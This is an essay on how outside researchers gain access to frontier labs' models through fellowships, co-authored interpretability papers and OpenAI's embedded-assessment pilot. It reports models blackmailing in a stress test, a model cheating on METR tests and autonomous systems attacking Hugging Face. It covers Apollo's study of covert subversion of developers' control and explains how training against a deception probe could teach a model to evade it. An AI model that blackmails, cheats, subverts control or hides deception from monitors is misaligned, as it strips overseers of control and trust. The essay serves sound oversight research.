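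Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run its own safety fellowship, but it does fund postdoctoral researchers at other institutions. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *New AI in genomics fellowship with the Sanger Institute and Google DeepMind* describes one example. In interpretability, Google DeepMind staff mainly mentor outsiders through MATS. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, has mentored about 50 MATS alumni, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship also had mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI.

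| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing | Stated access to the lab's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week for mid-2026 cohorts | About $15,000 a month | Mainly public APIs |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | 4 months | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Not stated | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year | Dedicated budget, size not stated | "Frontier models" |
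| Goodfire, autumn 2025 | 3 months | Not stated | All necessary costs | Not stated, but fellows work on core projects |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not stated | Computing support and API credits | No access to internal systems |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $8,000 a month | Not stated |

### Recruitment and the choice of research questions

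Critics can object that lab fellowships weaken independent research by hiring the people who do it and steering the rest towards the labs' own questions. The terms of Anthropic's programme partly support this objection. Anthropic's researchers propose the projects, and the programme pays more than three times MATS's monthly stipend, though MATS also provides housing and meals. Someone with offers from both would have a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic. Lu's affiliations with MATS and Oxford suggest that at least some fellows already had another route into research.

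Mentors can shape a project even when a nonprofit runs the programme. Lee Sharkey, who now works at Goodfire, asks in his MATS profile that projects at least draw on ideas from stochastic parameter decomposition, his team's method for splitting a network's weights into simpler parts. This is a normal condition for a supervisor to set, because mentors give the best advice on what they know. But when many newcomers learn the field this way, a few senior researchers' preferences can determine what a generation works on. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes each fellowship project as a bet on a research agenda.

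Anthropic says its fellowship brings in people who would otherwise not do safety research. When it launched the pilot, it argued that many talented researchers and engineers were interested in the field but unsure how to enter it. This is plausible because the program accepts people with no machine-learning background and pays them for full-time work, which mid-career engineers probably need before they can leave a job. Fellows' methods are also available outside Anthropic. Lu and colleagues published their code, and anyone with suitable hardware can download the models they used.

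The programme's effect on independence is harder to judge. Fellows aren't employees, but they depend on Anthropic for pay and supervision, and many probably hope for a job there. They have still published results that reflect badly on AI companies, including a stress test of 16 frontier models in which models from several labs used blackmail. The limits on access make such criticism less likely in interpretability, because a fellow who studies Qwen can't discover that Anthropic has misread Claude's internals.

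The strength of the objection depends mostly on what fellows would have done without the fellowship. Anthropic could help settle this by following up with applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them went on to do safety research elsewhere, the fellowship would mainly be changing who employs researchers and which questions they study. If most returned to unrelated work, the fellowship would be adding people to the field, and their dependence on one company for a few months would seem a minor drawback.

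## Joint projects and co-authored papers

Outside researchers without access to a private model's internals can sometimes co-author a paper with people who have it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested a method on three open-weight models and on Claude Haiku 3.5. Outside researchers did the work on the open models, and three Anthropic employees ran all the experiments on Claude.

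Other projects start inside the lab. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then built a version for open models called the circuit tracer, which came out in May.

| | Circuit tracer | Activation Oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the idea | Anthropic's interpretability team | A 2024 method called LatentQA, from outside Anthropic |
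| Project leads | Hanna and Piotrowski, as Anthropic fellows | Adam Karvonen, as a MATS fellow |
| Supervisors | Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic | Owain Evans of Truthful AI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic |
| Experiments on open models | Hanna and Piotrowski | Mainly Karvonen, with James Chua, Clément Dumas and Julian Minder |
| Experiments on Claude | Anthropic staff, for the earlier paper | Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong of Anthropic |
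| Other contributions | Decode Research put the tool on Neuronpedia | Arnab Sen Sharma and Daniel Wen built the classification datasets |
| Who approved publication | Not stated | Not stated |

### How the circuit tracer works

The circuit tracer draws an attribution graph of the features behind a model's prediction of a particular next word. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the procedure:

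1. **Replace.** Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The tracer uses transcoders to rewrite the output of every MLP as a sum of a few active features. Whatever a transcoder gets wrong goes into an error node, which nobody can interpret.
2. **Freeze.** The tracer runs the model on a prompt and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took. Each feature's input then becomes a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes.
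3. **Attribute.** For each feature, the tracer works backwards through the model once to calculate what everything before it contributed.
4. **Prune.** The full graph is too dense to read, so the user keeps only the most influential parts. Hanna and colleagues' example keeps the features and other nodes that carry 80% of the influence on the output, and 95% of the influence carried by the connections.
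5. **Test.** The user groups similar features by hand, labels the groups, and changes their strengths to see whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts.

For two features at the same token, the calculation in step 3 is short:

contribution of s to t = fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Here fₛ is the earlier feature's strength, dₛ is the direction it writes to, and eₜ is the direction the later feature reads from. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 2 and writes to (1, 0), and a "Texas" feature reads from (1.5, 1). The "Dallas" feature contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the "Texas" feature. If the transcoder's error was (0, −0.5), the error node contributes −0.5, for a total of 2.5. When the two features are at different tokens, the signal also passes through attention, which acts as a fixed matrix once the tracer has frozen it.

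Anthropic's researchers had prompted their own model with "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". Hanna and colleagues found the same intermediate step in Gemma 2 2B. Their graph on Neuronpedia groups six features from layers 4 to 20 under "Texas".

To test the graph, they ran the same question about Oakland and found a group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

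This shows that the features can control the answer, but the changes were drastic. A transcoder feature's strength is never negative in normal use, so multiplying it by −4 puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Hanna and colleagues also don't report what happens if they push equally hard on unrelated features. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) describes a gentler test, which suppresses one step at a time and looks at how the answer goes wrong. Without the "Texas" step, the model answered "Albany", the capital of a different state, and without the "capital" step, it answered "Texas". Both are the mistakes one would expect if the model takes these two steps.

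The reproduction can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude, but it shows that the method gives sensible results on a model anyone can check. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs within about two weeks of the release.

Each organisation supplied a part that the others would have struggled to replace. Anthropic had the algorithm and the graph viewer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope for the Gemma transcoders. Decode Research, co-founded by a MATS scholar, runs Neuronpedia and could offer the tool to people who don't write code. The fellows made the software efficient enough for models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools had stopped at 2 billion. The PyPI page for one version of the package, *circuit-tracer*, now lists transcoders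 for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion. Neuronpedia reports that the tracer now supports transcoders trained by researchers at Meta, and that OpenMOSS has added a way to trace attention.

### What five organisations found when they compared results

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a post called *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote the introduction, and other combinations of authors wrote the sections on replications and transcoders.

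Three groups had built the method separately. Besides the fellows' circuit tracer, EleutherAI had released a library, Attribute, and Goodfire had used an internal version to study how GPT-2 computes whether one number is greater than another. According to the post, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. But the models were small, and the behaviour the groups could explain was often less interesting than what Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

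Four teams also jointly compared eleven types of transcoder. Storing the training data alone was expensive, because the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens take up more than 130 terabytes. The teams' main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced through a graph back to the prompt rather than to error nodes.

The teams found that cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to every later layer, generally beat ones that imitate a single layer. The single-layer kind wasn't dramatically worse, though, and is much easier to train. Further training made one set of transcoders imitate GPT-2's output more closely, cutting a standard measure of divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but it slightly worsened their account of how the model reached that output, lowering the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

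The post contains few open disagreements between the organisations, but some results conflict. Skip transcoders, which add a simple direct connection from a layer's input to its output, gave no significant benefit on GPT-2 but seemed to help on Llama. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI, who had helped propose skip transcoders, co-wrote the section reporting these results.

A co-authored text can also hide differences of emphasis. Lindsey and colleagues write in the introduction that existing tools are good enough to answer many important questions about models. That same month, in a call for MATS applicants titled *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Neel Nanda described himself as fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering a model. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the joint introduction might not guess that Nanda was pessimistic about this.

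The authors are more direct about the method's technical limits:

- **Lost structure.** Earlier research had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Transcoders may reproduce the right outputs while breaking up the structure that produced them.
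- **One prompt at a time.** A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds any two numbers. Researchers have to compare many graphs to find a general rule.
- **Missing pieces.** Error nodes are sometimes so common that researchers can't follow the important part of the computation.
- **Attention.** Because the tracer freezes attention patterns, the basic graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

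Anthropic's researchers had described many such limits in the original paper. The joint post adds evidence that the problems persist when other people build the tools, so a simple coding mistake at Anthropic is an unlikely cause.

### Activation Oracles

With a circuit tracer, a researcher still has to work out what dozens of features mean. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English, so the researcher can ask it instead. The idea builds on LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024 for narrower tasks.

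Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Anthropic. The rest came from MATS, the research group Truthful AI, Northeastern University, EPFL in Switzerland and ENS Paris-Saclay in France.

An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researcher writes a question with a placeholder token for each activation, and the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, after the second layer:

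h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 2) then becomes (0, 5), and the oracle continues with (3, 9).

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it was supposed to adopt;
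- 336,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true;
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training took 10 hours on one H100 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which an independent researcher could afford. For Llama 3.3 70B, it took 90 GPU-hours on the more powerful H200.

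The tests were deliberately unlike the oracle's training. In one, researchers had trained copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen's team asked each model for the word, collected its activations as it avoided the question, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way.

| Test | Model | Oracle's result | Comparison |
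|---|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word | Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using internals |
| Recover a hidden instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using internals |
| Identify what harmful advice a model learned to give | Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for a method that needs tuning for each task |
| Recall facts about invented people | Three open models | About 14% | About 5% without oracle training |
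| Recall facts about invented people | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | Similar with less varied training data |

The best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals on all four auditing tasks, one of which is guessing a user's gender from a model that hides it. They matched or beat every method on three of the tasks. On the fourth, having the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is..." worked better than using its internals. A score of 2 on the harmful-advice test means only that an investigator identified the topic, such as finance, not that the model had become unsafe.

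Anthropic's staff ran two tests on Claude, recalling facts about invented people and classifying text. Both were simpler than the auditing tasks, which they didn't run. For the first test, they trained Claude on biographies, gave it only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as a favourite food. The score was 35% for Claude and 14% for the open models, but Claude's oracle also differed from theirs. Anthropic retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on, used activations from one layer instead of three, and replaced activations where the outside team added to them. Karvonen and colleagues say that either these differences or the way Claude stored the facts could explain the gap.

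The team had released its code and open models, so outsiders soon tried the oracles. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found them of little use on safety tasks. A conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes answers that were too vague to be wrong, or confidently false when the researchers pressed for detail. It also attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that, giving information a person could get by reading the text.

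Some of the poor results came from the scoring. In a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always said "No". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) instead measured the probability it gave to "Yes". When they compared a sycophantic example with an ordinary one, that probability was higher for the sycophantic example 83% of the time.

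Bauer and colleagues also tried to fix the real problems. They wrote new training questions about what a model would go on to think, choosing ones that couldn't be answered from the preceding text alone. This and three smaller changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores zero. They still call the gain in ability marginal and say that the oracles frequently make things up. Asking repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time, but when at least eight of ten attempts agreed, the shared answer was right 94% of the time. That level of agreement occurred in only 19% of cases.

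### MATS and Neel Nanda's stream

MATS supported the work that introduced Activation Oracles, the work that critiqued them and the work that tried to fix them, all within about six months of the first paper. Its mentors, many of them from labs, run streams, each with its own research agenda. Applicants rank the streams, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers.

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, has an unusually long selection process. In the 2025 call, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 of them entered a five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects then had 12 weeks in Berkeley to write a paper. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a similar online phase for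 the next round.

Each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the 12 weeks. The scholars do the coding and experiments, while Nanda helps them choose a problem, design tests and decide when to give up, which he describes as lending them his "research taste". The call doesn't promise access to Gemini, Google's private model, and the two oracle projects he supervised both used open models.

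By August 2025, Nanda's 50 or so scholars had produced more than 30 MATS papers. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The first paper on transcoders also came out of his stream, so the circuit tracer, which uses transcoders, is partly a product of MATS. MATS now says he has worked with about 60 scholars.

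MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. It says 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. These figures cover every subject MATS supports, including policy and biosecurity, so they give only a rough idea of its record in interpretability.

The citation count also credits MATS with work that many other people did. MATS's publication list includes *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which has 19 authors, only one of them a MATS fellow. *Emergent Misalignment*, an influential paper on how training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in other contexts, has one fellow among its eight authors. Nanda's figures are easier to interpret because he supervised the papers himself and says that almost all recent scholars were joint first authors.

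### What outsiders gain and what they give up

Like a fellowship, co-authorship gives outsiders direction from a lab's researchers, and it probably also brings their work attention. Anthropic presented the oracle method on its own research site in *Activation Oracles*, where researchers at other labs were likely to see it. More unusually, co-authorship lets inventors learn whether their method works on a private model, which they could not otherwise find out.

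Those results are hard for anyone else to use. An appendix describes the Claude oracle in general terms, but doesn't give the layer, the learning rate or the constant that scaled the activations. Such details may have seemed unimportant, or Anthropic may have wanted to keep them private. Critics found the vague answers and text inversion in the Qwen oracles because they could download those oracles. Nobody outside Anthropic can test whether the Claude oracle has the same problems.

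Companies also usually review staff papers before release, so Anthropic could probably have delayed or changed either project. The Activation Oracles paper lists who designed, ran and wrote what, but not who approved its release, and readers can't tell whether anyone removed a result.

There is little sign that labs use this power to protect interpretability's reputation. The landscape post sets out serious problems with Anthropic's method. AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reports that an AI investigator did best with tools that don't use model internals. But these findings concern methods and specially altered models. They would harm a lab less than evidence that one of its products behaves badly, so they are a poor guide to how review would work in that case.

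Credit has been fairly generous in these projects. Hanna and Piotrowski are joint first authors, with their Anthropic mentors last, and Anthropic named them and the Neuronpedia team in its announcement. Affiliations are less informative. The circuit tracer paper lists Hanna under the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski under Anthropic, though both did the work as fellows. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) lists MATS and the Anthropic fellowship for its two lead authors. Any measure of independent research that counts papers by affiliation will therefore depend on how it classifies such researchers.

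Outside co-authors could make private results more convincing by choosing the prompts, scoring and comparison methods before the lab's staff run anything. Readers would still have to trust the lab to report the numbers correctly, but the lab would be less able to choose a test that favors its method. For the Claude oracle, Anthropic's staff chose a learning rate using validation results and other tests not reported in the paper. Karvonen and colleagues say that other choices would have changed some of the numbers but not the basic findings, a claim only Anthropic can check.

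## Outside researchers working inside a lab

In the Activation Oracles project, only Anthropic's staff could run the experiments on Claude. OpenAI is now letting outsiders work on its models in its offices. On 16 November 2026, it announced pilot agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Only Goodfire's assignment centres on model internals, and its findings will go first to OpenAI's researchers.

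### Goodfire's work on training runs

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform. Their main objective, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Researchers could use a simple form of monitoring in which they run the same prompts through a series of training checkpoints and record a probe's average score for deception. If the score stays near 0.1 for five checkpoints and jumps to 0.6 at the sixth, they know which stretch of training to examine.

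Goodfire has tried debugging models by looking for the causes of their behaviour in training data and code from Ai2, a nonprofit that develops fully open language models. Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behaviour before a full training run. It also traced a drop in safety to individual preference examples, each of which gives the model two answers with one marked as better, and tested targeted changes to reduce the problem. To do the same at OpenAI, Goodfire would need the training data as well as access to the model's internals. OpenAI lists training data among the resources assessors may receive, depending on what each assessment needs.

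Using interpretability to change a model's training is riskier than using it to monitor the model. Suppose a probe for deception reads only the first number of an activation, so it scores (3, 1) as 3. If training penalises high scores, the model might learn to carry the same information in the second number, as in (0, 3). The probe would then give a score of 0 even though the model was just as deceptive. Monitoring alone doesn't push the model to do this, but engineers who keep adjusting the training until the probe's scores drop could produce a similar result by accident.

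Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discussed this danger in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They agreed that their techniques for shaping training were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. They also argued that AI is advancing too fast for researchers to ignore any possible way to control it, and that the risk depends on exactly how training uses the probe. OpenAI's three stated aims for Goodfire don't make clear whether Goodfire's readings will influence training directly.

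### What the other three will assess

OpenAI wants the assessments to complement its safety cases. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, a safety case combines specific, testable claims about a model into an argument that the company is managing its risks adequately. Assessors can check the claims one at a time.

| Assessor | Team and duration | Question | Access |
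|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data; monitoring systems; some researchers |
| METR | No figures found | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far? | Sampling from checkpoints; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records |
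| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; no team size found | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests; past transcripts; safety case documents |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear counterexample would refute the second or third claim, but no amount of testing could fully confirm either. The fourth is even harder to confirm, because any subversion that left no visible reasoning might be missing from the evidence.

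Apollo notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is continuing its joint work with OpenAI. The two have already tested training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It has also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of the monitors OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour.

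These three assignments mostly involve reading what models wrote and running new tests on the models. An assessor can read activations from a checkpoint only if OpenAI lets them run the necessary code. METR's access, for example, is described as sampling, which means generating text.

### The rules for working on site

OpenAI decides the scope of each assessment with the assessor and can adjust it later. Transluce can ask for more access during an assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a public record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

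Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI provides, though they can use some of their own tools. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This makes leaks less likely, but it also gives a company some control over who assesses it.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such a rule would matter in interpretability, where researchers often change employers, but its value depends on its length and whom it covers. Transluce's published terms mention screening for conflicts but no cooling-off period.

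OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, which covers most of what an assessor sees inside a company. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model, so it might find a serious problem that it can't tell the public about.

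Findings have some protection against disappearing altogether because Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. According to Constantin, OpenAI's general principles for outside assessments give labs time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for an exploitable security flaw, but a long delay could leave the public relying on outdated information about a model's safety.

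Conversations with employees come under a separate rule. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this on the strength of the conversation. It has two options:

1. It can establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs.
2. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

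The rule keeps mistaken remarks out of a public report. But employees are most useful when they know something that isn't in the records, and in those cases OpenAI can prevent publication. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. This is an improvement on some of OpenAI's earlier contracts. The extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the contract's terms as confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything.

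The older arrangement didn't always prevent unflattering results from being published. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's communications and legal team had reviewed and approved it. METR still reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Readers can't tell from the summary what METR might have written without the review.

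### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders had worked inside OpenAI before the pilot. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated on site at OpenAI, mainly using transcripts of what the models had done.

Transcripts suit this kind of investigation because investigators must first establish which actions the models took and in what order. Neither NPR nor Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, mentions access to activations or weights in describing the work, so it is unclear whether the investigators could also examine the models' internals. If Goodfire's assignment goes as planned, it will be the clearest case so far of outsiders studying the internals of a frontier lab's private models.

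The incident also strengthened the argument for letting outsiders in earlier. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester who sees only the model would miss.

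For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. This work covered more of a company's practices than a test of one model would, but METR could publish only the non-public details that the companies approved.

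In October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that OpenAI was still developing its policies on contact with outsiders during the investigation. They feared that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to talk to outside experts, and that OpenAI might use it to justify giving auditors less access. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

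The pilot's rules partly achieve this, because an employee on the approved list can talk to an assessor without guessing whether the conversation is allowed. But the dismissed researchers also wanted close, informal contact between staff and outside experts, and approved lists and attestations make that harder.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and leaders of other frontier companies also supported the idea. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter setting out what would make such assessments credible. Its conditions are a useful standard for judging the pilot.

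| What the letter's signatories ask for | What is known about the pilot |
|---|---|
| Access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and spaces as senior staff doing comparable work | Selected resources for each assessment; Transluce must ask for anything more |
| Candid, direct conversations with relevant staff | Apollo can speak freely only to pre-approved employees |
| Editorial control, with time-limited redactions on a few specified grounds | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can seek to redact any non-public information |
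| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board | Transluce can contact the board's safety committee directly |
| Protection against retaliation, including secure funding | No terms found |
| No ownership by frontier companies, and no other significant business with them | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI; Anthropic has invested in Goodfire |

Transluce says the access in its pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months earlier, so Transluce has accepted less access than he had called the minimum. Transluce describes the pilot as a first step and intends to return for a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

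Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help assessors notice what they are missing. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

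Korbak distinguished auditors with employee-level access from outsiders "hired to do a specific job". He concluded that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to run it voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under an agreement with the White House, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

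OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of standards is only a partial excuse, because the AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that METR and Transluce have used. A company that wanted to honour a promise of employee-like access could also have started with the access it gives its own safety staff.

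Narrow access weakens some assessments more than others. METR can learn a lot about a single training run from its checkpoints and records. Narrow access does more harm to Apollo's claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, because the best evidence of an attempt might be an employee's puzzled message about something a model did. Apollo might never hear of that message without access to Slack or unrestricted conversations with employees.

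The assessments are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Apollo plans two reports from its four-month pilot, but they will cover different questions, so comparing them won't show whether OpenAI has improved. Before the pilot, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded work might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

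Anthropic's progress on its own pledge is harder to judge. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up development of new models. NPR credits the report with raising concern about AI that builds more powerful AI, so it shows that outsiders can obtain and publish important information about Anthropic. But NPR cites the report as an example of outside evaluators' work in general, and it doesn't establish that Anthropic has given anyone employee-like access.

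### Goodfire's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Goodfire has a closer commercial relationship with the labs than an ordinary auditor should. According to The Information, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire's Nick Cammarata. Mowshowitz passes on a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

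The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the episode still creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI might renew its offer or become a major customer, so Goodfire has a reason to keep it happy. Anthropic's investment creates a different problem, because Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of a competitor's models. OpenAI has to trust that nothing confidential reaches Anthropic, and a sceptic could suspect Goodfire of exaggerating flaws in OpenAI's models. The first conflict could make Goodfire too lenient on OpenAI and the second too harsh, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

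It is unclear whether Goodfire meets the standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Anthropic is a minority investor and doesn't control the company, so its stake may not count as the ownership the signatories had in mind. Their rule against other significant business with frontier labs is harder to follow for a company that sells interpretability tools. Whether Goodfire breaks that rule depends on its contracts with OpenAI and other labs.

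Payment is a further complication, because even a fixed fee can influence an assessor that hopes for another contract. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all outside assessors compensation that didn't depend on their results, and some declined it. Transluce has declined it here, apart from letting OpenAI cover its computing and workspace. The published description of Goodfire's role doesn't mention payment.

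Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That would be a serious criticism of an audit, but it matters less for a debugging service, because OpenAI can check Goodfire's findings itself. If Goodfire tells OpenAI's engineers that a batch of examples made a model less safe, they can remove the batch, retrain a small model and see whether the problem goes away.

The public can't make this check. Goodfire will publish findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information, and, as with the Claude oracle, nobody outside will be able to repeat the analysis. Goodfire's publications will therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe. An assessment by Transluce or another assessor without Goodfire's commercial ties would be more convincing, provided OpenAI also gave that assessor access to the model's internals.

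### Who can take part

OpenAI chose organisations for the pilot, and neither Transluce's terms nor NPR's account mentions a way for individuals to apply. An unaffiliated researcher's most realistic route is to get a job at one of the four chosen organisations. Transluce invites enquiries about open roles, but a new recruit would still have to join the embedded team and pass OpenAI's screening. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship isn't another route, because its fellows have no access to internal systems.

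It makes sense to start with organisations because they can sign contracts, train staff in security and take responsibility for leaks. But this excludes people whose main contribution is a new idea. Someone who invents a better lens using an open model may have to hope that Goodfire tries it on OpenAI's models and publishes the result.

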